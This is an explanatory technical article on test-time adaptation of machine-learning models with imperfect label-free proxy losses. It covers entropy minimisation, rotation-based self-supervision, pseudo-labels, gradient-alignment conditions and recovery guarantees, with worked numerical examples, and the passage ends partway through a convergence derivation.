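# Test-time adaptation with an imperfect proxy loss: what can and cannot be guaranteed

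## Updating a deployed model without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most models keep their parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, fixed after training, but an adapting model continues to change them during use. Because it has no labels (correct answers), it cannot directly lower the task loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Instead, it lowers a proxy loss, computed from the inputs and the model's own outputs, in the hope that this also lowers the task loss.

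The method took shape in image classification around 2020. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread into language models, robotics and healthcare. The theory is more recent. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the goal precisely enough to prove theorems about how soon an algorithm can bring the task loss back down after the data change, and how reliably the loss stays down.

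### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and it can be hard to see. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, ships and airplanes. In 2018, Recht and colleagues assembled 2,000 new photographs, CIFAR-10.1, following the original procedure as closely as they could. People classify both sets equally well and notice no difference between them. Yet a network trained for *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) misclassified 8.9% of the original test images and 17.4% of the new ones.

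Other shifts are more obvious, such as fog in front of a car's camera. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images. The developer may not know which scanner the hospital owns, and rules may forbid hospitals from pooling their images, so the developer cannot train for every scanner in advance. Fresh labels would help, but someone has to produce them, and the hospital needs predictions in the meantime.

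### The adaptation loop

Zhou and colleagues analyse the simplest version of the procedure. At step t a batch of inputs arrives. The model, with its current parameters θₜ, predicts an answer for each of them. It then computes the proxy loss on the same batch and takes one small step in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (estimated gradient of the proxy loss at θₜ)

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The step size η, also called the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. The process then repeats with the next batch, using no labels. Because the model makes its predictions for a batch before updating on it, each update affects only the predictions for later batches.

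Everything now depends on the proxy, and researchers have tried many.

### Three proxies

The best-known proxy loss is prediction entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible classes. For class probabilities p₁, p₂, … it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability. Lowering it makes the model's predictions more confident. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a model by minimising entropy alone. It adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters, and recomputes those layers' means and variances from the incoming data.

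On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial corruption (such as noise, blur and weather effects), the unadapted network was wrong 40.8% of the time and Tent 14.3%. Most of that gain came from recomputing the means and variances, which lowered the error to 17.3% without any gradient step on the entropy. In those runs Tent adapted to the data before predicting. In the predict-then-update loop, Tent had 44.0% error on a corrupted version of the much larger ImageNet, against 49.9% for recomputation alone.

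A second kind of proxy is the loss on a task whose labels can be generated from the input itself. In test-time training, Sun and colleagues rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation. The network has a shared lower part that extracts features and two branches, one that classifies the object and one that predicts the rotation. Both branches are trained together before deployment, so unlike Tent, the method requires a change to the original training. On a new image, gradient steps on the rotation loss change the shared part, and the object branch then uses the new features. The update comes before the prediction, the reverse of the order in the loop above. In the online version, the network takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next.

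Training on the rotation task favors features that distinguish up from down, which helps with some objects more than others. On a set of video frames, online test-time training raised accuracy on dogs to 22.4%, from 15.5% for the same two-branch network left fixed, but did not change accuracy on airplanes. Even people often cannot tell how a picture of a plane against open sky has been rotated, and black margins on many of the frames let the network predict the rotation without using the plane. On CIFAR-10.1, test-time training reduced the error from 16.7% for the fixed two-branch network to 15.9%, a small part of the error that the shift had added.

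The third proxy treats the model's own predictions as labels. In "hard" pseudo-labelling, the most probable class becomes the label, and the update raises its probability. In "soft" pseudo-labelling, a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, provides its full set of probabilities as the target for the copy being trained, the student. Rusak and colleagues point out that entropy minimisation is soft pseudo-labelling with a teacher that changes at every instant along with the student. Both forms reinforce the model's existing predictions. Some of the labels will be wrong, which Rusak and colleagues treat as inescapable. A common precaution is to discard predictions below a confidence threshold, but this can remove much of the data.

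### What lowering entropy does to a 60/40 prediction

Suppose a model with two classes gives probability 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The entropy of this prediction is 0.673 (in natural logarithms). The model computes a score for each class, and the probabilities depend only on the gap z between the scores. The probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so p = 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p) = −0.097. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the entropy widens the gap to 0.503, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.623 and lowers the entropy to 0.663.

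That calculation does not use the true label. If the picture shows a cat, the usual task loss (cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) falls from 0.511 to 0.473, but if it shows a dog, the loss rises from 0.916 to 0.976. The proxy improves by the same amount in both cases. Training on a hard pseudo-label pushes the model in the same direction about four times as strongly, with a slope of −0.4.

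If the model is well calibrated, so that six in ten of its 60% predictions are right, sharpening those predictions with an entropy step slightly raises their average task loss, from 0.673 to 0.674, because 0.6 was already the best probability to report. Sharpening one prediction in isolation also cannot correct a mistake, because the favoured class stays the same. The entropy step can therefore reduce errors only through the parameters that different inputs share, when a change driven by some images alters the predicted class of others. Wang and colleagues also use this sharing to block a trivial solution. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised by putting all the probability on the top class, so they optimise shared parameters over a whole batch. They justify the use of entropy empirically, having found that more confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct.

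Each proxy relies on a different assumption about when the model's guesses can be trusted. According to Niu and colleagues, entropy requires a model that stays reasonably calibrated on the new data, a self-supervised task must be relevant to the real one, and pseudo-labels must be mostly right at the start. If the assumption fails, adaptation can reinforce the model's mistakes.

### The terms a guarantee uses

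The expected loss is the average loss over the current data distribution, rather than the loss on one batch. Guarantees concern the expected versions of the task loss ℓ and the proxy loss ψ. As an example with a single parameter θ, let the expected proxy loss be ½θ² and the expected task loss be ½(θ − 0.2)². The expected proxy loss is lowest at θ = 0, the proxy optimum, while the expected task loss is lowest at θ = 0.2, the task optimum, so the proxy is slightly wrong.

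The loop can compute the proxy loss only on a batch, not its expected value over the distribution, so it uses a stochastic gradient, a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Suppose each input is a number x, with mean zero across the distribution, and the proxy loss on one input is ½(θ − x)². The expected loss is then ½θ² plus a constant, and its gradient at θ = 1 is 1. A batch whose inputs average 0.3 gives a gradient of 0.7 instead. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size.

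*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives the standard definitions of three properties that describe the shape of a loss.

- **Smoothness.** A function is L-smooth if moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance; the gradient of ½θ² is θ itself, so L = 1.
- **Strong convexity.** A function is μ-strongly convex if it is still convex (it nowhere bends downward) after one subtracts (μ/2)‖θ‖²; subtracting ½θ² from ½θ² leaves zero, which is convex, so μ = 1.
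- **The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition.** A function satisfies it with constant μ if its height above its minimum is never more than the squared length of its gradient divided by 2μ; for ½θ² the height is ½θ² and the squared gradient is θ², so μ = 1 again, with exact equality.

Under the PL condition, the gradient is nonzero wherever the loss is above its minimum. The condition is strictly weaker than strong convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on the work that gave the condition its name, stress that it allows several minimisers and even non-convex functions. It still guarantees fast progress on a smooth function. With exact gradients and a step size η of at most 1/L, each step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most 1 − ημ. For the loss ½θ² with η = 0.1, this bound is 0.9 and the true factor is 0.81.

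Zhou and colleagues assume that, within some fixed distance of the starting parameters, the task loss is smooth and satisfies the PL condition, and the proxy loss is smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity is the most demanding of these assumptions. The entropy of the 60/40 prediction, for example, keeps falling as the score gap grows and never reaches a minimum. If entropy is strongly convex at all, it can only be when averaged over many inputs with shared parameters, and only near the starting parameters. Zhou and colleagues also assume an alignment condition that links the gradients of the two losses.

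### What counts as recovery

Excess risk is the task loss minus a reference level. Zhou and colleagues use the task loss at the proxy optimum as the reference, arguing that an imperfect proxy limits what adaptation can attain. In the one-parameter example, that level is ½(0.2)² = 0.02. Excess risk can then be negative, since a model at the task optimum, θ = 0.2, has zero task loss and so an excess risk of −0.02. Measuring from the task optimum instead would be closer to what a user cares about.

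Theories of learning from a stream of data usually bound the total or average excess risk over time, which can hide periods when a deployed model performs badly. Suppose two systems each process 1,000 batches after a shift. One has an excess risk of 0.1 throughout, while the other has an excess risk of 1 on the first 100 batches and zero afterwards. Both average 0.1, but a car running the second system drives badly for the first 100 batches after it enters fog. If the weather changes again during those batches, the excess risk may never fall to zero.

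So Zhou and colleagues ask for something else. Suppose one shift happens and the distribution then stays put. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-recovery once its excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ at each later step. The recovery time τ is the number of updates this takes:

τ(ε, δ) = the smallest t such that, at every step u ≥ t, the probability of an excess risk above ε is at most δ.

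The phrase "at each later step" means that the probability applies to each step separately, not to the whole run, so failures may cluster. With δ = 0.1, an algorithm meets the definition even if it fails at every step in one deployment out of ten and never fails in the other nine. The definition is stricter than an average about when performance must be good, but it does not limit how bad a failure may be.

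The one-parameter example shows why keeping risk low is a separate requirement from reaching low risk. If θ starts at 1 and is updated by exact gradient steps on the proxy with η = 0.1, each step shrinks θ by a tenth. There is no noise, so δ is irrelevant.

| Updates | θ | Proxy loss | Task loss (excess over task optimum) | Excess over proxy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.5000 | 0.3200 | 0.3000 |
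| 8 | 0.430 | 0.0927 | 0.0266 | 0.0066 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0492 | 0.0065 | −0.0135 |
| 15 | 0.206 | 0.0212 | 0.0000 | −0.0200 |
| 27 | 0.058 | 0.0017 | 0.0101 | −0.0099 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 |

If we measure from the proxy optimum with a target of ε = 0.01, the model reaches the target after 8 updates and stays within it. If we measure from the task optimum, the model reaches the target after 11 updates, is almost exactly right after 15, and is outside the target again at 27. The proxy loss falls at every step, so it doesn't reveal that the model has started to get worse. Stopping after 15 updates would prevent this, but we would need labels to know when to stop.

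## When a proxy loss still points toward the true objective

A small gradient step on the proxy loss lowers the task loss if the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product, meaning that the downhill direction for the proxy is also at least partly downhill for the task. The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the angle between them is below 90 degrees, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. With a single parameter, the inner product of the gradients is the product of the two slopes.

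### One step on one input

In 2020, Sun and colleagues proved a condition under which one gradient step on a self-supervised loss lowers the task loss on a single input x, whose true label y is hidden from the model. The theorem assumes that the task loss on x is convex and β-smooth, and that the gradients of both losses have norm at most G. If the inner product of the two gradients exceeds some ε > 0, then a step of size η = ε/(βG²) on the self-supervised loss lowers the task loss.

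The reason fits in one line. A β-smooth function can rise above its tangent by at most β/2 times the squared distance moved, so

new task loss ≤ old task loss − η⟨task gradient, proxy gradient⟩ + (βη²/2)‖proxy gradient‖².

The middle term is the gain from moving in a useful direction, and the last is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. With the step size above, the gain is more than ε²/(βG²) and the reduction is at most half that amount. Sun and colleagues use convexity in their proof, but this calculation needs only smoothness, so the result also holds for smooth non-convex losses. In practice, the step-size condition is harder to satisfy than convexity because it depends on ε, which depends on the task gradient and therefore on the missing label.

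They illustrate the condition with a small linear version of their network, in which one shared layer feeds an output for each task. With squared-error losses, the inner product of the gradients on the shared layer is

(error on the real task) × (error on the self-supervised task) × (inner product of the two outputs' weights) × ‖x‖².

Suppose the real prediction is 2 too low, the self-supervised prediction is 1 too low, the weight vectors for the two predictions have inner product 0.5, and ‖x‖² = 1. A step of size 1 on the self-supervised loss then reduces the real error from 2 to 1.5, and a step of size 4 reduces it to 0. If the self-supervised prediction had instead been 1 too high, a step of size 1 would have increased the real error to 2.5. Only the self-supervised error is available at test time, and it doesn't show whether a step will reduce the real error or increase it.

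Sun and colleagues then looked for the same relationship in their image classifier, which is not convex. They tested it on 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set (15 types of corruption at five severities). For each version, they averaged the inner product over the images and compared it with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 when the network returned to its original weights after every image, and 0.89 for the online variant.

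This was early evidence that gradient agreement matters outside the convex case, but the correlations probably overstate its importance somewhat. An inner product grows with the lengths of the gradients as well as their agreement. Heavier corruption plausibly lengthens both gradients and leaves more mistakes to fix, so some of the correlation may reflect the severity of the corruption rather than gradient agreement. The points are also averages over whole test sets, whereas the theorem applies to one image at a time.

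### A condition for a whole region

A deployed model takes many steps, and each one changes the place where the gradients need to agree. Zhou and colleagues therefore impose a condition on every parameter setting within some distance r of the starting model. It uses the expected losses, ψ for the proxy and ℓ for the task:

⟨∇ψ(θ), ∇ℓ(θ)⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² − ζ, with α > 0 and ζ ≥ 0.

In (α, ζ)-alignment, the alignment strength α measures how much of the task gradient is present in the proxy gradient, and the alignment bias ζ is how much misalignment the definition allows.

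Dividing both sides by ‖∇ℓ‖ turns the left side into the component of the proxy gradient along the task gradient, and the right side into α‖∇ℓ‖ − ζ/‖∇ℓ‖. With α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, the component is at least 0.99 when the task gradient has length 2, so the bias hardly matters. At length 0.2, the bound is zero. At length 0.1, it is −0.15, so the proxy gradient may point against the task gradient.

The value of α depends on the scale of the proxy loss, so it does not measure the angle between the gradients. Multiplying the proxy loss by ten multiplies both α and ζ by ten without changing any direction. The condition also does not constrain the part of the proxy gradient perpendicular to the task gradient. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the proxy gradient is (0.5, 10), the inner product is 0.5, which satisfies the inequality with α = 0.5 and no bias, even though the vectors are 87 degrees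 apart. The perpendicular part harms the task loss only through curvature, and a small enough step keeps that effect under control.

Satisfying the condition for some α and ζ also means little by itself. Zhou and colleagues assume that gradients have length at most G, so ζ = (1 + α)G² always works, even for a proxy that points in exactly the wrong direction. A proxy should instead be judged by how small ζ can be relative to α.

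### Where the guarantee runs out

For a very small step of size η, the task loss falls by about η times the inner product, which is at least η(α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ). The inequality therefore guarantees improvement only while the squared norm of the task gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖², is above ζ/α.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition converts this threshold on the gradient into one on the loss. Wherever the task loss is more than ζ/(2αμ) above its minimum, the squared norm of its gradient exceeds ζ/α, so a small enough step against the proxy gradient lowers the task loss.

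Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning at the proxy optimum, which they assume lies inside the region. ∇ψ is zero there, so the alignment inequality reduces to ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ ζ/α. The task loss at the proxy optimum is therefore at most ζ/(2αμ) above its minimum in the region. This bound, the bias floor, limits the damage from minimising the proxy perfectly, but the actual damage may be smaller.

Checking the inequality requires labelled data because it contains the task gradient. Zhou and colleagues used labelled benchmarks to estimate the alignment of Tent's entropy loss. They found that the alignment was positive in their standard tests but negative when successive images were strongly correlated.

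### The one-parameter example

The example from the previous section has proxy loss ½θ² and task loss ½(θ − 0.2)², whose gradients are θ and θ − 0.2. To verify that α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02 work, subtract the right side of the alignment inequality from the left:

θ(θ − 0.2) − 0.5(θ − 0.2)² + 0.02 = ½θ².

A square is never negative, so the condition holds for every θ. It holds with equality only at θ = 0, the proxy optimum.

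| θ | Proxy gradient | Task gradient | Inner product | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Between θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, the proxy gradient is positive and the task gradient is negative, so each small step that lowers the proxy loss raises the task loss. The model in the previous section got worse after 15 updates because the 16th moved θ below 0.2, and every later one moved it further from the task optimum.

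The threshold ζ/α is 0.04, which corresponds to a task gradient of length 0.2, so there is no guarantee anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The proxy still helps between 0.2 and 0.4, where the gradients agree, but it does harm between 0 and 0.2. A missing guarantee is therefore not evidence of harm, and the inequality alone is not enough to tell the two halves apart.

### One pair of losses, many constants

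The values 0.5 and 0.02 are not built into the two losses. With d = θ − 0.2, the alignment inequality for a general α becomes

(1 − α)d² + 0.2d + ζ ≥ 0.

If α is below 1, the left side is a parabola with minimum ζ − 0.01/(1 − α), so the smallest bias that works for every θ is ζ = 0.01/(1 − α). Since μ = 1, the bias floor is then ζ/(2α) = 0.005/(α(1 − α)). If α is 1 or more, no finite ζ works for every θ.

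| α | Smallest ζ | Bias floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

The floor is lowest at α = 0.5, where it equals 0.02. It can't be lower because the task loss at the proxy optimum is 0.02 above its minimum.

A high α by itself therefore does not show that a proxy is good. Describing this proxy with α = 0.9 instead of 0.5 suggests stronger alignment, but the losses are identical and the guarantee permits almost three times as much damage. A low bias ζ does not show that a proxy is good either, since the pair with the smallest ζ in the table is tied for the worst floor. Far from the optimum, the larger α gives a better bound on early progress, even though its bound on the end point is worse. At θ = 1, the guaranteed inner product is 0.476 with α = 0.9 and only 0.30 with α = 0.5, while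 the true value is 0.8.

### The same inequality in biased gradient descent

Optimisation theorists had already studied this inequality in work on biased stochastic gradient descent, where an algorithm tries to minimise a function f using gradient estimates g whose average differs from the true gradient ∇f. One source of bias is compression. When several computers train a model together, they can save bandwidth by sending only the k largest of a gradient's d entries. Test-time adaptation fits the same description if f is the task loss and g is the proxy gradient on a batch.

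Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compared eight sets of assumptions from earlier work and proposed a ninth that is weaker than all of them. Its central requirement is

⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ b‖∇f‖² − c,

where E[g] is the average of the estimate. With b = α and c = ζ, this is the alignment inequality, although Zhou and colleagues do not cite the paper and require the inequality only near the starting model. Demidovich and colleagues add a limit on the average squared length of g. That limit would be useless alone, since an algorithm that used −∇f would satisfy it while climbing steadily uphill. In the analysis of test-time adaptation, the bounds on gradient length and noise play this second role.

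Compressing a gradient to its largest entries introduces a bias that can slow the descent but doesn't move its end point. The k largest of a gradient's d entries carry at least a fraction k/d of its squared length, so sending 10 entries out of 100 gives b = 0.1 and c = 0. The error shrinks with the gradient and disappears at the minimum. In contrast, a proxy whose optimum has a nonzero task gradient always needs a positive c, because the left side of the inequality is zero at that optimum.

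Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, separate the two kinds of error explicitly. In the notation of this section, they bound the difference between the gradients by

‖∇ψ − ∇ℓ‖² ≤ m‖∇ℓ‖² + φ², with m below 1.

The number m is the relative bias, which vanishes with the task gradient, and φ² is the absolute bias, which does not. (They write ζ² for φ²; it is a different quantity from the ζ of alignment.) Converting this bound to the alignment form takes two steps. First write ∇ψ as ∇ℓ plus the difference, which gives

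⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ = ‖∇ℓ‖² + ⟨∇ψ − ∇ℓ, ∇ℓ⟩.

An inner product is never below minus half the sum of the two squared lengths, so the right side is at least ½‖∇ℓ‖² − ½‖∇ψ − ∇ℓ‖². Inserting the bound on the difference then gives

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ ((1 − m)/2)‖∇ℓ‖² − φ²/2.

So α = (1 − m)/2 and ζ = φ²/2, the same constants that Demidovich and colleagues list.

In the one-parameter example, the gradients θ and θ − 0.2 differ by 0.2 everywhere, so the relative bias is zero and the absolute bias is 0.2² = 0.04. These convert to α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02 when the cross term is split evenly. Other splits give the other rows of the table above. The even split always gives the lowest ratio of ζ to α of any split, and the resulting bias floor is φ²/(2μ(1 − m)). Ajalloeian and Stich prove that biased descent converges to this same level, apart from noise.

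The conversion works in one direction only. Demidovich and colleagues construct a problem in which the inner-product condition holds but the bound on the difference fails. A simpler example is a proxy loss equal to three times the task loss. The two gradients then differ by twice the task gradient, so if gradients can grow without limit, no m below 1 and fixed φ² can bound the difference. Yet the two losses have the same minimizers, and alignment holds with α = 3 and ζ = 0. Entropy and rotation losses have no natural common scale with the task loss, so a condition that tolerates rescaling suits them better.

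### A proxy with no bias

Some problems allow a proxy loss whose expected gradient equals the task gradient. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel, 2022) gives the example of removing noise from a signal.

Each observation y has n entries and is the sum of a signal and random noise. The signal always lies in the same d-dimensional subspace, with an average squared size of 1 in each of the d directions, while the noise spreads over all n directions with variance s in each. The model has learned the subspace from training data. To estimate the signal, it keeps the part of y inside the subspace and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor a between 0 and 1. Shrinking loses some signal but removes more noise. The expected squared error is

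d[(1 − a)² + a²s],

and the best factor is a = 1/(1 + s). Suppose the noise variance was 0.25 in training and is 1 after deployment. The model then uses a = 0.8, with an error of 0.68 per direction, when the best factor is 0.5, with an error of 0.5.

An obvious label-free loss is data consistency, the squared distance between the output and the observation. The output that best matches the noisy observation has no shrinkage (a = 1) and an error of 1 per direction. Adapting with this loss alone makes an already poor model worse here, because the proxy gradient opposes the task gradient from the first step.

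Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues correct this by adding 2ad/(n − d) times the squared length of the part of y outside the subspace. That part contains only noise, so its squared length divided by n − d estimates the noise variance. On average, consistency contributes d(1 − a)²(1 + s) + (n − d)s and the correction contributes 2ads. The sum is

d[(1 − a)² + a²s] + ns,

which is the true expected error plus a term that does not depend on a. The proxy and the task therefore have identical gradients with respect to a, so α = 1 and ζ = 0. Adaptation uses a single observation rather than the average, but when d and n are large the two nearly coincide.

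The construction works because the observation contains a direct measurement of what changed, the noise variance. It also requires that nothing else changed. If the signals moved to a different subspace, part of the signal would fall outside the learned subspace, and the correction would treat that part as noise. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues stress that this loss suits a change in noise variance and will not work for other shifts.

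Their practical experiments used a consistency loss without this correction to reconstruct magnetic resonance images from incomplete scans. They trained a network on knees, tested it on brains, and scored its output by structural similarity to the correct image, where 1 is a perfect match. With ordinary training, the network scored 0.852, while the same network trained on brains scored 0.919. When they included the consistency loss in training and then minimised it on each test scan, the knee-trained network scored 0.9225 and the brain-trained network scored 0.9234. Across four kinds of shift, the procedure closed between 87% and 99% of such gaps.

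Even so, minimising the proxy fully would have made the image worse, because the network eventually fits the measurements it has instead of the underlying image. They held back some of each scan's measurements and stopped when the error on those began to rise, which was close to the point where the image was best. In the one-parameter example, finding the right time to stop required labels. The held-back measurements could replace labels here because they contain enough information about the correct image, but a photograph to be classified comes with no part of its label.

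### Matching the proxy to the training loss

Classification needs another approach. Goyal and colleagues (2022) proposed one, conjugate pseudo-labels, and Wang and Wibisono (2022) analysed it in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*.

Many losses have the form f(h) − ⟨y, h⟩, where h is the vector of class scores and y is the label, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For a given y, the scores that minimise the loss satisfy ∇f(h) = y. So if a model's scores were already optimal for an input, one could read the label off as ∇f(h). The recipe uses ∇f(h) as the pseudo-label whether or not the scores are optimal, which gives the proxy loss

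f(h) − ⟨∇f(h), h⟩.

For cross-entropy, f(h) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, and ∇f(h) is the vector of predicted probabilities. The resulting proxy is exactly the prediction entropy that Tent minimises. The recipe therefore supports using entropy when the model was originally trained with cross-entropy, and a different proxy when it was trained with another loss. Goyal and colleagues found that conjugate labels did better than hard labels on many image benchmarks.

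That reason does not prove that the bias is small. If the pseudo-label stayed fixed during the update, as a real label would, the gradient with respect to the scores would be ∇f(h) − ∇f(h), which is zero. The model therefore moves only because the pseudo-label changes with the scores. For the calibrated 60/40 prediction of the previous section, the expected task gradient is zero because the prediction is already the best one to report, but the entropy gradient is −0.097, so the update moves the model away from that prediction.

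Wang and Wibisono compare the two kinds of label in a model simple enough to solve. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and their inputs form round Gaussian clouds centred at q and −q. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ and makes the fewest errors when w points in the direction of q. The starting classifier is better than chance, so ⟨w, q⟩ is positive.

They train with squared error, ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)². The conjugate pseudo-label is then the score ⟨w, x⟩, and the proxy is −½⟨w, x⟩². For the negative result on hard labels, they remove the noise, so that every input is exactly q or −q. Let q = (1, 0) and let w start at (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from q. Every update is a multiple of q, so the second entry of w never changes and the angle to q depends only on the first. With hard labels, the first entry stops growing at 1, where the score matches the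 pseudo-label. This leaves w at (1, 0.5), still 27 degrees from q. With conjugate labels and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the first entry by 1.1, so it grows without bound. After 50 updates, w is within half a degree of q.

Hard labels fail here only because they don't reach the direction of q. The starting classifier is better than chance and there is no noise, so every hard label is correct. The hard-label loss is therefore the true squared-error loss, and the gradients align perfectly. The final classifier also makes no errors on these inputs. Its direction would matter if noise came later. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction and no further updates, the classifier (1, 0.5) would misclassify 3.7% of inputs, compared with 2.3% for a classifier in the direction of q. The example therefore shows a weakness of squared error as a stand-in for accuracy, but reveals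 little about misleading pseudo-labels.

For conjugate labels, the positive result also covers noisy clouds, provided each update averages over the whole distribution. Each step then multiplies the ratio of w's component along q to the rest of w by 1 + η‖q‖²/(1 + ησ²), where σ² is the noise variance, so the angle shrinks exponentially. This holds even though the proxy −½⟨w, x⟩² is concave and has no minimum, and so falls outside the assumptions of Zhou and colleagues. w grows without limit, but this doesn't affect the predictions because they depend only on its direction.

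The advantage depends on the loss as well as the labels. Wang and Wibisono prove that with logistic or exponential loss and no noise, both kinds of label reach the right direction if the starting classifier has a large enough component along q, but only at a logarithmic rate. Conjugate labels were faster in their simulations.

All these results require a starting classifier that does better than chance. The proxy −½⟨w, x⟩² has the same value at w and −w, so it gives no information about which cloud belongs to which class. If ⟨w, q⟩ starts negative, the same updates rotate the classifier toward −q just as quickly, and it ends with the highest error rate possible for a linear classifier of this form.

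## How much bias an update rule can tolerate

The alignment inequality guarantees that one small, exact step on the proxy loss lowers the task loss wherever the task gradient is large enough. A deployed model takes many steps, each computed from a noisy batch, and its user wants to know how often the result will be bad. Zhou and colleagues answer this for the simplest update rule, the predict-then-update loop with a fixed step size η. Their Theorem 3.9 gives a sufficient condition, the feasibility condition:

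ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2.

If it holds and η is suitably small, the loop achieves (ε, δ)-recovery after a number of updates of order

(C_φ/(Bα²ε)) · log((Δ_W + ε)/ε).

B is the number of inputs in a batch, C_φ is a factor of at least 1 that grows with the correlation between successive inputs, and Δ_W is an upper limit on the size of the shift. In this theorem, excess risk is the task loss minus its value at the proxy optimum.

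The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions about the shape of the two losses near the starting model. It also assumes that gradients have length at most G, that the gradient on a single input has variance at most σ², and that the parameters never leave the region where these assumptions hold. Zhou and colleagues do not prove this last property, and a long enough run of unlucky batches could move the parameters outside the region.

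The proof is a standard descent argument followed by Markov's inequality, an elementary bound on how often a random quantity can be large.

### The lowest possible excess risk

Markov's inequality applies only to nonnegative quantities, but excess risk over the proxy optimum can be negative. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on this excess risk, which is half of Zhou and colleagues' Lemma D.1.

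The bias floor from the previous section, a = ζ/(2αμ), gives that limit. Let R denote the task loss at the proxy optimum and ℓ_min the lowest task loss in the region. R is at most ℓ_min + a, and no parameters in the region have a task loss below ℓ_min, so the excess risk is never below −a. In the running example, a is 0.02, and the model at θ = 0.2 has an excess risk of exactly −0.02.

The derivation of the floor assumed that the proxy gradient is zero at the proxy optimum. It would fail if the optimum were on the edge of the region, where the gradient can be nonzero.

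The other half of the lemma adapts the PL condition to the new reference level:

‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2μ × (excess risk over the proxy optimum).

The right-hand side of the ordinary PL condition contains the gap between the loss and ℓ_min. Since R is at least ℓ_min, the excess risk over R is never larger than this gap, so the inequality still holds when the excess risk replaces it. Where the excess risk is negative, the inequality holds trivially.

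### One noisy update

Let g be the proxy gradient that the model computes from a batch. Since the task loss is L-smooth,

new task loss ≤ old task loss − η⟨∇ℓ, g⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g‖².

Sun and colleagues used the same inequality for a single step on a single image. Here g is random, so we average the inequality over the possible batches. Zhou and colleagues assume that g averages to the true proxy gradient ∇ψ, whatever the earlier batches contained. The inner product then averages to ⟨∇ℓ, ∇ψ⟩, which is at least α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ by the alignment condition. The average of ‖g‖² is ‖∇ψ‖² plus the variance of g, and this sum is at most G² + σ²C_φ/B.

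It remains to replace ‖∇ℓ‖² by 2μ times the excess risk, using the lemma, and to subtract R from both sides:

new expected excess ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ) × (old expected excess) + ηζ + (Lη²/2)(G² + σ²C_φ/B).

Each update removes a fixed fraction of the excess risk and adds one term for the bias and another for the gradient's length and noise.

The bound is loose in the running example. With θ = 1, η = 0.1 and no noise, the excess risk is 0.30. The factor 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 reduces this to 0.27, the bias adds 0.002, and the proxy gradient, which has length 1, adds 0.005. The bound on the new excess risk is therefore 0.277, while the true value is 0.225. Most of the difference arises because the alignment condition guarantees an inner product of only 0.30 at θ = 1, while the actual value is 0.80.

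### Many updates

Applying the inequality repeatedly shrinks the starting excess risk by the same factor each time. It also shrinks everything added along the way, so the additions form a geometric series whose sum is at most 1/(2ηαμ) times one addition. After t − 1 updates,

expected excess ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ)^(t−1) × (starting excess) + ζ/(2αμ) + (Lη/(4αμ))(G² + σ²C_φ/B).

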